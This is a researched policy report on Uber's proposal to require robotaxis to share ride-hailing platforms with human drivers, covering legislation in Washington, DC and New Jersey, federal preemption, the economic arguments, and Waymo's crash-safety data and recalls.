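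Lewis George said the technology was still in a test phase and that "D.C. cannot be a guinea pig". Parker said he supported bringing robotaxis to the city but was concerned about existing jobs and whether the bill's benefits would reach the people who stood to lose out. He also objected that the bill allowed vehicles for up to ten passengers, which union officials had told him could take work from unionized transit. According to Bash, the opponents wanted more work on motorcades, protests, pedestrians and labor rights. All said they would like to see robotaxis in the city eventually.

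Allen argued that robotaxis do not drive drunk, distracted or tired, and that DC could lead on treating workers well. Business leaders feared that Maryland or Virginia would act before DC did. That risk was not pressing in November, because bills had failed in both states earlier that year.

The complaint about haste has some basis, because committee members had only two or three days to review a rewrite that changed the fees, the cap, the testing rules and the labor provisions all at once. The cars themselves would still have been slow to arrive. Even if the council had passed the rewrite in 2026, the law would have needed the mayor's signature, a 30-day review by Congress and money in an approved city budget. DDOT could then have taken 225 days to open applications, and Rogers thinks paid rides were unlikely before 2028.

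A new attempt is likely. Lewis George told Allen that she wanted her administration to work with him to "get deployment right". She will be mayor when it happens, and labor will probably have more influence over the terms than in 2026.

### Uber and the outcome in DC

There is no public evidence that Uber's lobbying changed a vote, though changing one would have been enough to sink the bill, which failed on a tie. The opponents' reported reasons don't include Uber, a hybrid network or a right to choose a human driver. Their concern about jobs overlaps with what Uber told the council, but unions had been making that argument for months, with rallies outside the council building, and Parker said one of his objections came from labor. Press accounts don't give Silverman's reasons separately from the group's.

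Uber's response to the rewrite is also unknown, as Rogers, Fox 5 DC and Bash report none. The rewrite could have raised Uber's costs by requiring it to bargain collectively with its DC drivers, which the May bill did not. The caps, however, would have suited Uber. If they applied to each permit holder, Waymo's own app could have offered at most 200 cars, while Uber could have carried the cars of several partners and come closer to the citywide limit of 800.

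The defeat gave Uber part of what it wanted, because Waymo can't build a driverless business in Washington before Uber's partners are ready. But those partners are shut out too. If the council returns to the subject in 2027, Uber will have to make its case again to a city government where the unions have a stronger ally.

### New Jersey's pilot program

The bill for New Jersey's three-year pilot has two versions, S1677 in the Senate and A3968 in the Assembly. Senators Andrew Zwicker and Gordon Johnson sponsor the Senate version. Both versions changed considerably in the spring of 2026.

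As introduced in January, A3968 would have required a licensed operator in every car who could take manual control at any time, according to LegiPlex's *New Jersey Assembly Bill A3968* (2026). Companies would also have had to register their cars and carry liability insurance. The radio station New Jersey 101.5 reported that the proposal required a human driver for the full three years, and that Waymo warned this could delay driverless service until 2028.

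That version would have made Uber's 85% quota pointless during the pilot, because every car would have had a driver and no platform would have had any driverless rides to count.

On May 11, the Senate Transportation Committee replaced the text of S1677 with *An Act establishing a fully autonomous vehicle pilot program* (New Jersey Legislature, 2026). The words "fully autonomous" are new in the title, and the bill now concerns companies the state transportation department has authorized to operate such cars. The New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026), a research group at Rutgers University, describes a pilot on public roads, with a task force to help officials plan for crashes and breakdowns. Its summary refers to companies operating driverless vehicles, which suggests that the human operator could eventually leave the car, but it is unclear how long the operator would have to stay in it first.

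The Assembly bill may be stricter. Trenton Journal's *New Jersey moves closer to driverless car testing* reports that the Assembly's science and technology committee passed A3968 unanimously, and that the cars would be tested at secure, non-public sites for three years before moving onto public roads. If that is accurate, no one could ride in a robotaxi during the pilot. A quota of the same length would then have nothing to restrict, so Uber's wording could matter only in the Senate's version.

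State officials would decide which companies took part. New Jersey Globe's *Senate panel approves bill that would create autonomous vehicle pilot program* describes a version in which the transportation department would run the pilot in consultation with the Motor Vehicle Commission, and a nine-member task force would oversee it.

Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026. FastDemocracy's *A 3968* (2026) shows that an Assembly committee reported a substitute on June 1 and that the Appropriations Committee scheduled a hearing for June 23. On June 26, LegiScan's *NJ S1677* (2026) still listed the Assembly bill's last action as June 1, so the committee probably did not approve it at the hearing, although such trackers can run late. The legislative session runs through 2027, so the sponsors have another year.

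No legislator is known to have introduced Uber's language. S1677 still lacked it in mid-July, and there is no record of a later amendment adding it. LegiScan lists the Senate and Assembly bills as the same, so the Assembly's version probably lacked it too. Unlike in DC, a bill is still pending that could be amended to include it.

### What the SELF DRIVE Act would override

If New Jersey adopted a hybrid-network rule, Waymo might look to Congress for a way around it. The main federal bill on self-driving cars is H.R. 7390, the U.S. Congress' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026). Its stated subject is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's authority over automated vehicles.

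Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reports that the House bill would preempt state laws on self-driving cars and allow cars without steering wheels. An industry group that represents Waymo and others has pushed for the bill, while unions have opposed it.

The preemption is narrower than that suggests. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* quotes the central clause, under which a state could not prohibit a manufacturer, "in whole or in part", from making, selling, importing or bringing into interstate commerce an automated vehicle or driving system, provided the manufacturer had developed a safety case. A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for its intended use.

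States would keep their powers over traffic, registration, inspection, insurance, consumer protection and the environment, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarizes legislation. They would lose some of their power to make manufacturers report crash data.

A rule about ride-hailing networks would probably fall outside the clause. Waymo could still build its driving system, bring its cars into New Jersey, and register and insure them. It would break the law only when it sold a ride through an app that had no human drivers. The same car, with the same software, would be legal on Uber or Lyft. By contrast, the New Jersey bill's sensor requirement would exclude a car because of its design, which is much closer to what the federal bill forbids. It requires cameras plus at least two other kinds of sensor, which Axios says would effectively ban Tesla's camera-only robotaxis.

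Waymo could still argue that a law closing off its service prohibits the introduction of its cars "in part", because it does not sell cars to the public and its only reason to bring them into a state is to run that service. The argument would be stronger against New Jersey's 85% quota, which directly limits the number of driverless rides, than against the looser rule Uber requested in DC. But to accept it, a court would have to read a clause about making and selling vehicles as covering the sale of rides. A state could also defend the rule as consumer protection, since Uber presents it partly as a way to preserve riders' choice.

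FastDemocracy's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) lists no action on the bill since a House subcommittee approved it by 12 votes to 11 on February 10. Smart Cities Dive reports that members voted against it because they were worried about overriding state law and about weak data reporting. Gus Bilirakis, who chairs the subcommittee, has offered a replacement text, the U.S. Congress' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026). Its sections cover safety requirements, testing, disabling a car's controls and the security of connected vehicles, and none has a title about ride-hailing. Any bill that the present Congress has not passed when it ends on January 3, 2027, will expire.

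Supporters had another route in the highway bill that Congress was due to renew by September 30. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, found that the bill's section on automation borrows from the SELF DRIVE Act but concentrates on commercial motor vehicles, which are mainly large trucks and buses. A law on automated trucks would be unlikely to settle who may sell rides in a robotaxi. The House committee responsible for the SELF DRIVE Act had passed part of its contribution to the highway bill without any major provisions on self-driving cars. Ogozalek (2026) reported in *Graves* that in July the House postponed its floor vote on the highway bill until after the August recess.

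Congress has a more direct power over Washington, DC. Every law the council passes goes to Congress for review before it takes effect. If the council adopted a hybrid-network rule, Waymo could ask Congress to block it without having to show that it conflicted with federal vehicle law.

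## Uber's case for requiring mixed networks

Uber made its public case in May 2026 through a policy paper, a LinkedIn letter from Uber president Andrew Macdonald, and testimony by Javi Correoso to the DC Council. The paper, *Unlocking the Promise of Autonomy*, argues that cities do better when robotaxis and human drivers share a network, but it does not propose a law requiring this or mention a human-driver quota. Correoso did ask for a law, probably at a May 26 roundtable that had been announced by DFHV, the city agency for taxis and ride-hailing.

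Uber meant the paper to help open markets where robotaxi bills had stalled. "We keep trying the same thing, and it hasn't worked," Harry Hartfield, Uber's director of autonomous vehicle and AI policy, told Axios. He said robotaxis would not succeed in Chicago, Boston or New York unless companies dealt with the hard issues. Uber therefore concedes in the paper that robotaxis could mean "less work for many drivers over the long run".

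### Busy hours and sudden failures

Demand for rides rises and falls through the day, and the number of drivers tends to follow it, because more people log on when they can earn more and many go home when requests fall. A robotaxi fleet can't expand for just one evening. Uber argues that a company without human drivers must own enough cars for its busiest hour, which leaves many of them underused and puts extra strain on the electricity grid.

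Suppose a city needs 1,000 cars on an ordinary afternoon and 2,000 on a Saturday night. A robotaxi-only service would have to buy 2,000 cars and leave half of them idle most afternoons, or let riders wait longer and pay more on Saturday nights. A mixed network could keep 1,000 robotaxis busy all week and add 1,000 human drivers on Saturday night. The platform pays nothing for a driver who stays at home, although the driver still pays for the car.

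Axios' *Future of Mobility* reports that Uber plans to use robotaxis to meet steady demand and human drivers to cover spikes. Uber also says it can use robotaxis to deliver food during slow hours, but that advantage comes from owning Uber Eats and would exist without any human drivers.

In the example, robotaxis would provide most of the rides, so the demand argument is a good reason to have some drivers. It doesn't support New Jersey's 85% quota, which would also reserve most rides on an ordinary afternoon for drivers. Uber has to defend a quota that high on other grounds, chiefly that drivers need time to adjust.

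Human drivers are also a backup when a software fault, storm or blackout stops a whole robotaxi fleet at once, as Uber says happened recently in San Francisco and Wuhan, China. Uber argues that rare events become routine as services grow. Its *Q4 2025 Prepared Remarks* (2026) report more than 40 million trips a day, including deliveries, so a one-in-a-million event would happen about 40 times a day. At Waymo's 500,000 rides a week, it would happen about once every two weeks.

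Human drivers can back up robotaxis only if there are enough of them. If drivers normally provide 85% of a platform's rides, they could cover for the missing robotaxis by taking about 18% more rides. If they provide 40%, they would have to take 150% more, which is hardly possible at short notice. This is a better argument for a minimum number of drivers than for the rule Uber requested in Washington, which had no reported minimum.

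### Places and riders that robotaxis miss

Uber says it serves 8,000 US cities where robotaxis probably won't be workable for the foreseeable future. In cities that robotaxis do reach, it expects operators to favor wealthy central areas. It cites San Francisco, where robotaxis have spread into some of the richest neighborhoods but have not crossed the bay to Oakland. Uber accepts that some of these choices reflect the limits of the technology, but blames others on companies' wish to keep their cars busy. It compares the result to the years before ride-hailing, when taxis gathered at airports and downtown.

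A hybrid-network rule could help a town without robotaxis only indirectly, since people there would keep driving for Uber anyway. Drivers who work across a metropolitan area earn part of their income from trips in the busy center. If robotaxis took those trips, some drivers might quit, leaving fewer cars on the outskirts. Uber's paper does not state this argument, but its warning about a "two-tier" system seems to depend on something like it.

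The benefit of a mixed platform is clearer when a trip crosses the edge of a robotaxi's service area or starts in bad weather. The rider makes one request and gets a human driver if no robotaxi can do the whole trip.

Some riders also need a person's help. Uber's paper mentions older adults, people with folding wheelchairs and people with limited use of their hands or arms. A robotaxi can't put a wheelchair in the trunk. According to Ride AI, Correoso made this point to the council. The industry's record supports him. At the July hearing, Waymo's policy lead said the company had not found a wheelchair-accessible vehicle that worked with its sensors. Among the main robotaxi companies, only May Mobility offered wheelchair-accessible rides, and it kept a person on board to help with the ramp.

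This need would not end after three years, so the lasting right to a human driver that Uber requested in Washington would meet it better than New Jersey's temporary quota. Even that right would help only if the driver was willing to get out and lift a wheelchair, and reports of Uber's request don't mention a duty to do so.

### A slower change for drivers

Uber says that 61% of its drivers and couriers worldwide use the platform for fewer than 20 hours a week, and it describes the work as a safety net for many of them. It estimates that one robotaxi in California does the work of about four drivers. If thousands of robotaxis arrived within a few months, these workers would have little time to find other income.

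Uber argues that a mixed network allows a slower shift to robotaxis. A robotaxi-only app needs a large fleet from the start, because riders will give up on it if the nearest car is 25 minutes away. A mixed platform already has human drivers to keep waiting times short, so it can begin with a few robotaxis and add more gradually.

Uber supports its case by comparing cities. It says that in San Francisco and Los Angeles, where drivers compete with robotaxi-only services, drivers' hourly earnings fell in 2025 and they spent less of their time on trips. It says that in Austin, Atlanta and Phoenix, where robotaxis and drivers shared its app, trips rose and earnings held steady. The paper gives no figures for either group of cities.

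Phoenix is an odd city to include, because Uber never had more than a dozen or so Waymos there, while Waymo also ran its own fleet. If drivers' earnings held up in Phoenix, they did so even though Waymo offered rides through its own app, the kind of competition Uber blames for the decline in California.

Uber also warns that laws meant to protect drivers by tying benefits and protections to fares could draw robotaxis to the cities that have them, because higher labor costs make it more profitable to replace drivers. If a robotaxi ride cost $10 to provide, it would undercut a driver whose pay and benefits came to $12 a ride, but not one who cost $8. Uber itself would benefit from lower labor costs, but the incentive is real, and it would affect robotaxis on Uber's platform as much as those on Waymo's.

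Uber writes in the paper that new jobs in maintenance and remote operations are unlikely to absorb most of the affected drivers, and that governments and companies will need measures beyond the hybrid network. It promises to support independent research on local markets but does not propose a fund for displaced drivers or say what it would pay.

### The risk of a single supplier

In Washington, DC, Uber said the robotaxi bill could give Waymo a de facto monopoly, an argument it left out of its paper, according to AutoTechInsight's *Uber opposes Washington, DC, robo-taxi bill over Waymo monopoly concerns*. There was some basis for this concern in the May version of the bill, because its high fees and local testing requirement favored a rich company that had already driven many miles in the city.

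A shared platform could help smaller companies compete. A newcomer with 30 cars can't run a useful app, because most riders would open it and find no cars nearby. On Uber, human drivers would take the requests those 30 cars couldn't reach, and the cars could be busy from the first day. The Next Web reports that Uber's chief product officer, Sachin Kansal, described the company's role as "laying down the race tracks so we can work with multiple players".

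Newcomers could use Uber this way whether or not Waymo joined the platform. To justify a rule that binds Waymo too, Uber would have to show that a large service run through its own app could draw away so many riders that the shared platform no longer gave newcomers enough business.

### From a better network to a legal requirement

If mixed networks are cheaper and more reliable, companies should choose them without a law. A company that buys too many robotaxis for Saturday night pays for most of that mistake itself. The case for a requirement therefore rests on harm to others, such as drivers who lose their income, neighborhoods with poor service, and cities with more traffic. Uber writes that, "left to pure market dynamics", robotaxis will concentrate in wealthier areas. In a column carried by Jewish World Review, Liam Denning interprets Uber's paper as a claim that its network is something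 like a public good and that policy should therefore favor it.

Uber's wish for a managed transition could justify a temporary rule. New Jersey's quota would have given drivers time to look for other work and the state time to decide how to help them. Uber's leaders don't expect to need drivers forever. *The end of the driver's license* (Fore, 2026) reports Macdonald's prediction that nobody will need a license in 15 to 20 years. A three-year quota would cover only the beginning of that change, although an early limit might matter most if the first large fleets would otherwise arrive all at once.

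Correoso asked the council to protect riders' choice. That goal is a reason for a more lasting rule, because competition alone may not preserve a human-driven option. If most riders prefer cheap robotaxis and most drivers quit, the minority who need or want a driver may be unable to find one, even at a higher price. A legal right could prevent this, but someone would have to pay to keep enough drivers working.

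Uber also appeals to its own history. In his letter, Macdonald wrote that the company had given too little thought to how ride-hailing would change cities, and that this led to battles with regulators and a crisis at the company that "damaged trust for years". In Masters of Scale's *Uber’s swerve on gas prices, hotels & a driverless future*, he said ride-hailing had "happened to cities", which then had to respond, often in disputes that lasted years. He wants cities to be involved in the introduction of robotaxis, partly because a public backlash would slow a technology on which Uber's future depends.

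Few companies know more about such a backlash than Uber. Its experience is a good reason to agree on rules before large fleets arrive, but a weaker reason to choose this one. Uber opposed the DC bill, which also proposed rules in advance, including a fleet cap, a mileage tax and money to retrain drivers.

### Tolls, curb space and fleet-use standards

Uber's paper also discusses cars driving without passengers. Human drivers weigh their time against what they expect to earn, so many log off when demand falls. A robotaxi's owner has a reason to keep it on the street as long as the likely fares cover its running costs. Suppose an extra hour costs $3 in electricity and wear, and the car has a one-in-four chance of a $15 fare. The expected income is $3.75, so the owner keeps the car out, while a driver who wanted $20 an hour would have gone home. As robotaxis become cheaper to run, owners will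 have more reason to let them drive around empty. Correoso also raised empty cruising in Washington, according to The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup*.

The same incentive applies to robotaxis on Uber's platform. Uber responds that a mixed network needs fewer robotaxis and keeps each one busier, but it acknowledges that the effect on traffic will depend on what cities do. The paper lists congestion pricing, curb management, fleet-use standards and better links with public transit as possible measures.

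Congestion pricing charges vehicles for using crowded streets, so operators would pay for empty trips through downtown. Curb management could give robotaxis set places to stop, so they don't block a lane or circle while waiting for a rider. A fleet-use standard could require, for example, that cars carry passengers for at least a certain share of their miles. Uber's paper proposes neither a minimum share nor a toll rate, though Exame's *Temendo rivais que operam robotaxis, Uber pede lei em defesa dos motoristas* (2026) calls the proposed standards strict.

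A city could apply all of these measures to a robotaxi-only service. If they worked, they would deal with much of the traffic problem directly, and Uber would have to argue for a hybrid-network rule mainly by pointing to its benefits for drivers and for riders whom robotaxis serve badly. A fleet-use standard might still favor Uber, because its partners' robotaxis would sit idle for fewer hours than Waymo's if human drivers covered the busiest times.

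### Whether the rule was aimed at Waymo

In May, Uber responded to critics by telling Business Insider, "We will make no apologies for advocating for a hybrid future," according to Ride AI's *Doctors for AVs*. In July, it told WIRED that its position does not target any company. That denial is hard to reconcile with Uber's argument about monopoly, which names Waymo, but Uber can show that it favored mixed networks well before the two companies fell out.

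In February 2022, New Jersey was looking for partners for Trenton MOVES, a plan to bring on-demand autonomous vehicles to the state capital. Joshua Wilkenfeld, who handled regulation for Uber's autonomous business, sent the state a proposal. Uber had already sold its self-driving unit and did not begin its first pilot with Waymo until 2023. Wilkenfeld (2022) suggested that the state choose one or more robotaxi companies and that Uber provide the app residents would use to book rides.

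Wilkenfeld used the example of a resident who wants a ride to a train station. A robotaxi can take the trip only if both ends are inside its service area, the weather and time of day are suitable, and the passenger can manage without a driver's help. If one robotaxi company couldn't take the trip, Uber's platform would try another, and then send a conventional car. He called this a "hybrid network" and argued that it would extend the program to poorer areas where robotaxis might not be able to operate.

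Much of Uber's 2026 argument about coverage, weather and riders who need help was already in that proposal, so Uber did not invent the argument to hold back Waymo. Uber had a commercial interest even then, since it was offering to handle the bookings for a public program. Wilkenfeld presented human drivers as a backup for trips that robotaxis couldn't make. But he did not ask for a law, a quota or any limit on companies that sold rides through their own apps, and he did not mention drivers losing work to robotaxis.

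## The case against the requirement

Waymo says it does not oppose hybrid networks, but according to The Rideshare Guy, it does not support limiting robotaxis to specific types of network. On this view, riders should decide. If enough of them want the option of a human driver, they will use an app that offers both, and a company that offers only robotaxis will have to add drivers or lose business.

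Riders in Las Vegas can already choose between a robotaxi and a human driver. Someone who wants to be sure of a robotaxi can open Waymo's app, and someone who wants a person can open Uber's and turn down any robotaxi it offers. Uber's rule would close Waymo's app to protect riders who want a human driver, even though they can already get one. Riders who want a robotaxi might still get a Waymo on another company's platform, but only if that platform let them insist on a robotaxi, which Uber's does not yet do.

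Waymo itself limited riders' choice when it agreed to sell rides in Austin and Atlanta only through Uber. But Waymo could end that arrangement, whereas a law would bind every operator until it expired or lawmakers repealed it.

Waymo also has a practical reason to want its own app. eWeek notes that selling rides directly gives the company more control over pricing and expansion, and leaves it responsible for safety problems. On a shared platform, another company may decide where empty cars wait and which trips they take, while Waymo still answers to regulators for how they drive. A legal duty to share a platform would make it harder for Waymo to avoid disputes like the one over Uber's routing in Atlanta.

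### Rent and regulatory capture

The Next Web reports that Greg Rogers called Uber's plan an attempt at "regulatory capture" and argued that forcing one business model on a market makes everyone who wants to operate there pay rent. He also told the DC Council that the plan would not improve road safety or people's choice of transport.

Economists use "rent" for income that comes from controlling access to something instead of providing it. Suppose Uber kept $3 of a $15 robotaxi fare. That $3 would pay for a useful service if Uber had found a rider for a car that would otherwise have sat idle. But if the rider used Uber only because the law had closed Waymo's app, the $3 would be rent.

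Rogers, an ally of Waymo in DC, has a stronger case against the New Jersey draft than against the looser rule Uber requested in Washington. The New Jersey draft's quota would have favored the company with the most human drivers.

Critics also point to Uber's conduct in London. According to Tech Brew's *Uber's long road to robotaxis*, Uber began offering robotaxi rides there, ahead of Waymo, while trying to slow the spread of robotaxis in the United States. Uber can answer that its London app also has human drivers, so it is following the model it recommends. That is consistent, but it also means Uber does not object to robotaxis arriving quickly in a large city when they are on its own app.

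### Where other companies stand

Waymo is the only robotaxi company known to have opposed Uber's rule in public. Star-Telegram's *Labor sounds the alarm on Washington, D.C., driverless car bill* reports that Lyft and Tesla were both on the council's witness list for July. Neither is known to have taken a side on the rule. Lyft predicts that robotaxis and drivers will coexist, which is compatible with either position. Tesla has no human drivers, so it has as much reason as Waymo to oppose the rule, but its known difficulty in New Jersey is with the sensor requirement, which was not in Uber's draft.

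Zoox has not taken a public position either. The rule would not affect its rides on Uber, but it would limit Zoox's freedom to sell rides on its own. There is no report that the trade association for Waymo and other self-driving companies has commented on hybrid networks.

Much of the public argument comes from two companies, Waymo and Uber. Ars Technica's *Waymo doubles spending on lobbying in robotaxi battle with Uber* (2026) reports that Waymo spent more than $1 million on federal lobbying from April to June, over twice as much as a year earlier. Uber spent a similar amount, while Zoox and Tesla each spent far less.

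Objections to the DC bill's fees, mileage tax and caps, such as those Ibrahim raised in Reason, are separate from objections to requiring robotaxis to share a platform with human drivers. Uber proposed none of those terms, and a company could reject all of them without having any view on the shared-platform requirement.

### What the crash studies compared

Ibrahim also argues that keeping robotaxis off the road leads to more deaths, and Axios reports that doctors have joined the lobbying to present the cars as a public health imperative. The argument applies to Uber's rule too, because if robotaxis injure fewer people per mile than human drivers, a law that reserves rides for human drivers will result in more injuries.

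The largest body of evidence comes from Waymo, which publishes a comparison of its cars with human drivers. The latest version covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. The count includes injuries to anyone in the crash, inside or outside the Waymo, regardless of who was at fault.

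Waymo had 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death than average drivers would have had over the same distance, about three instead of about 58. It had 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. The smallest improvement, 48%, was in rear-end crashes, which a careful driver can do less to prevent because the driver behind often causes them.

Waymo compares its crash rate with that of everyone who drives a passenger vehicle on ordinary streets in the same areas, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It takes the human rate from police reports and raises the injury figure to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which matters because dense districts have more crashes. The human rate it uses for San Francisco is 6.71 per million miles, more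 than three times the rate for Phoenix.

The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven too little to compare, and can't adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more common late at night. Waymo's cars also drive some of their miles with nobody inside to injure. Those empty miles probably explain only a little of the difference, because crashes that set off an airbag were also 82% less common, and a Waymo's airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car.

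Waymo also says its cars have not yet driven enough miles for a statistical finding about deaths alone. In its published simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The serious-injury figures make Ibrahim's claim about lives plausible, but there isn't enough road data to confirm it yet.

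The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that car insurers fund, found nearly the same figure for injuries. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (July 23, 2026) reports reductions of 81% in injury crashes per mile and 68% in all crashes that a person would typically report to the police.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) used crash reports that self-driving companies filed with federal regulators from 2021 to 2024. The companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while human drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported. To make the comparison fair, the researchers read the crash descriptions and kept only the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. These made up 22% of the 736 crashes that happened on public roads with the automation engaged.

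Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so the researchers could not calculate a crash rate for any other company. Waymo had 64 such crashes in driverless operation over about 50 million miles. People drove about 222 billion miles in the same places and years.

| | Waymo's comparison | IIHS study |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, through June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021–2024 |
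| Places | Phoenix, San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta | Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin |
| Comparison group | All human drivers of passenger vehicles, on surface streets | All human drivers in the same areas |
| Human crashes counted | Police reports, with an allowance for unreported injury crashes | Police reports |
| Fewer injury crashes per mile | 82% | 81% |

The IIHS results are based on only 64 crashes, so the figures for single cities are uncertain. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was especially small. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable to the police. If people in San Francisco report a smaller share of their crashes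 than people elsewhere, human drivers there would look safer than they are.

Overall, the study's design may understate Waymo's advantage. The researchers counted Waymo crashes that should have been reported, but for human drivers they could count only crashes that were reported. Their decisions about individual crashes could have caused errors in either direction.

The two studies are not fully independent, because most of the miles IIHS examined are also in Waymo's total and Waymo supplied the mileage for both. IIHS does add the judgment of researchers who don't work for Waymo. Its president, David Harkey, concluded that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", and warned that the current federal reporting system could not keep track of a large expansion. Reading every report by hand will become impractical as the number of robotaxis grows.

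The main weakness of both studies as evidence about Uber's rule is the comparison group. A quota would protect rides with ride-hailing drivers, who may crash more or less often than the average motorist. They are probably less likely to be drunk, but some work very long days, and they have to watch a phone for the next request. Waymo says there are no public crash and mileage data that would allow a comparison with ride-hailing drivers.

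In a study of 25 million miles with the insurer Swiss Re, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population. It still had 90% fewer than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so it doesn't do well merely because its cars are new. The human drivers' habits and hours remain possible explanations. Uber records its drivers' trips and could help settle the question by publishing their mileage and crashes.

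### How many injuries a rule might cause

The difference between Waymo's two rates gives a rough estimate of what each driverless mile is worth. If M is the number of miles, in millions, that moves from human drivers to robotaxis:

Injury crashes avoided = (3.77 − 0.67) × M = 3.1 × M

Suppose the New Jersey draft had kept Waymo from opening in the state with 200 cars. If each car gave 20 rides a day, at 6 miles per ride including the trip to the pickup, the fleet would have driven about 8.8 million miles in a year. Human drivers covering the same distance would have had about 27 more injury crashes than Waymo's cars. One or two of those would have involved a serious injury or a death.

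The 6 miles per ride is an assumption, and nobody knows what the crash rates would be in New Jersey. The estimate changes a good deal with the rates chosen:

| Rates used | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Injury crashes avoided per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Waymo's areas | 3.77 | 0.67 | 27 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 0.67 | 53 |
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 0.56 | 12 |
| Ride-hailing drivers who crash half as often as average | 1.89 | 0.67 | 11 |

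A quota reduces safety only if it causes robotaxis to replace fewer human-driven miles. If Waymo put the same 200 cars on Uber and stayed under the limit, the cars would drive roughly the same miles with the same software, and the number of injuries would hardly change. Uber could add driverless rides for years before reaching the 15% limit.

If Waymo stayed out of New Jersey, it could send the 200 cars to another city, because it does not yet have enough cars for every place it wants to serve. That city would then get the safety benefit instead of New Jersey. The country as a whole would lose safety benefits only later, once Waymo had more cars than it could use in open markets.

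Other robotaxi companies might also take Waymo's place through Uber. Their cars could be as safe, but the public can't check because the companies don't publish their driverless mileage. The federal safety agency, NHTSA, opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after it launched in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Opponents of Uber's rule often cite Waymo's record as if it applied to robotaxis in general, but Teoh and colleagues limit their results to the vehicles they studied.

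Some robotaxi riders would otherwise have walked, taken a train or stayed at home. Their trips add to the miles driven and bring a small extra risk of a crash. The formula omits these miles because it counts only those that a person would have driven.

The estimate also depends on what would happen without the rule. A hybrid-network rule would probably mean fewer driverless miles than a law that let Waymo open freely. But Washington passed no robotaxi law, so it has no paid driverless miles for the rule to reduce. If including the rule had gained the bill the one extra vote it needed, those miles would have increased. Nothing in the opponents' reported reasons suggests they would have supported the bill in exchange for the rule, but lawmakers in another state might.

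### Emergency scenes and closed freeways

Crash rates leave out some of the harm a robotaxi can do. If one blocks an ambulance for five minutes, a patient may die without any collision. On July 8, NHTSA (2026) wrote to driverless car developers that it had found "a clear pattern" of the vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke and traffic cones.

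NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote that emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases" and that he expected developers to fix the problem. He named no company, but Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) identified Waymo as his target. He also didn't say how many incidents there had been, so his comments can't show whether robotaxis obstruct emergency crews more often than human drivers do.

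NHTSA's press release on the letter, *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, also lists steps the agency has taken to remove regulatory barriers for robotaxis, so it was not calling for fewer of them.

Waymo's trouble with road construction is better documented. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains the company's account. On two days in April, six Waymos in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones. On May 18, seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. The software had either failed to recognize the construction zone or put too much weight on avoiding other hazards.

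Waymo restricted freeway driving and decided on June 8 to recall all 3,871 of its vehicles that could drive on freeways without a human driver. It began returning to freeways on June 25 and completed the recall, a software update, by June 29.

The update did not solve the problem. Another 11 Waymos entered closed freeway lanes from October 1 onward, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). Three did so on November 9, three days after Waymo changed its operating limits to reduce the risk. None of the 11 caused a collision or an injury.

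California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The order took effect on November 11, and the department announced it the following Tuesday. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes the department's finding that the cars "pose an imminent hazard to public safety". The department cited three Waymos that entered a closed section of Route 101, and one that tried to pass highway patrol cars as they slowed traffic on Interstate 280.

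The order does not apply to surface streets, and it will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo also suspended driverless freeway trips in other states. It had offered freeway trips in only five of its 13 operating areas, according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways*.

On November 19, Waymo filed two more recalls. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo had not finished the remedy when it announced that recall. The other followed a collision and concerns intersections where an officer directs traffic by hand. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of recalled cars at 4,488, the whole driverless fleet.

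NHTSA is also examining whether an update from late 2025 stopped Waymos from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Federal investigators are separately looking into a Waymo that struck a child near a Santa Monica school in January.

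These incidents don't overturn the crash comparisons, which already include every Waymo collision on ordinary streets that injured someone. But Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where some of the incidents happened, so its 82% figure can't show that the cars are safer there. In two cases, a problem continued after Waymo installed what it called a fix. The cars all run much the same software, so a mistake in one is likely to appear in others.

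This could be an argument for introducing robotaxis more slowly, so that companies have time to find such faults while fewer cars are on the road. New Jersey's quota might have had that effect on some companies. Waymo cites modeling by the RAND Corporation, a research organization, which found that introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. RAND's result supports early use in general but doesn't show that Waymo was ready for freeways.

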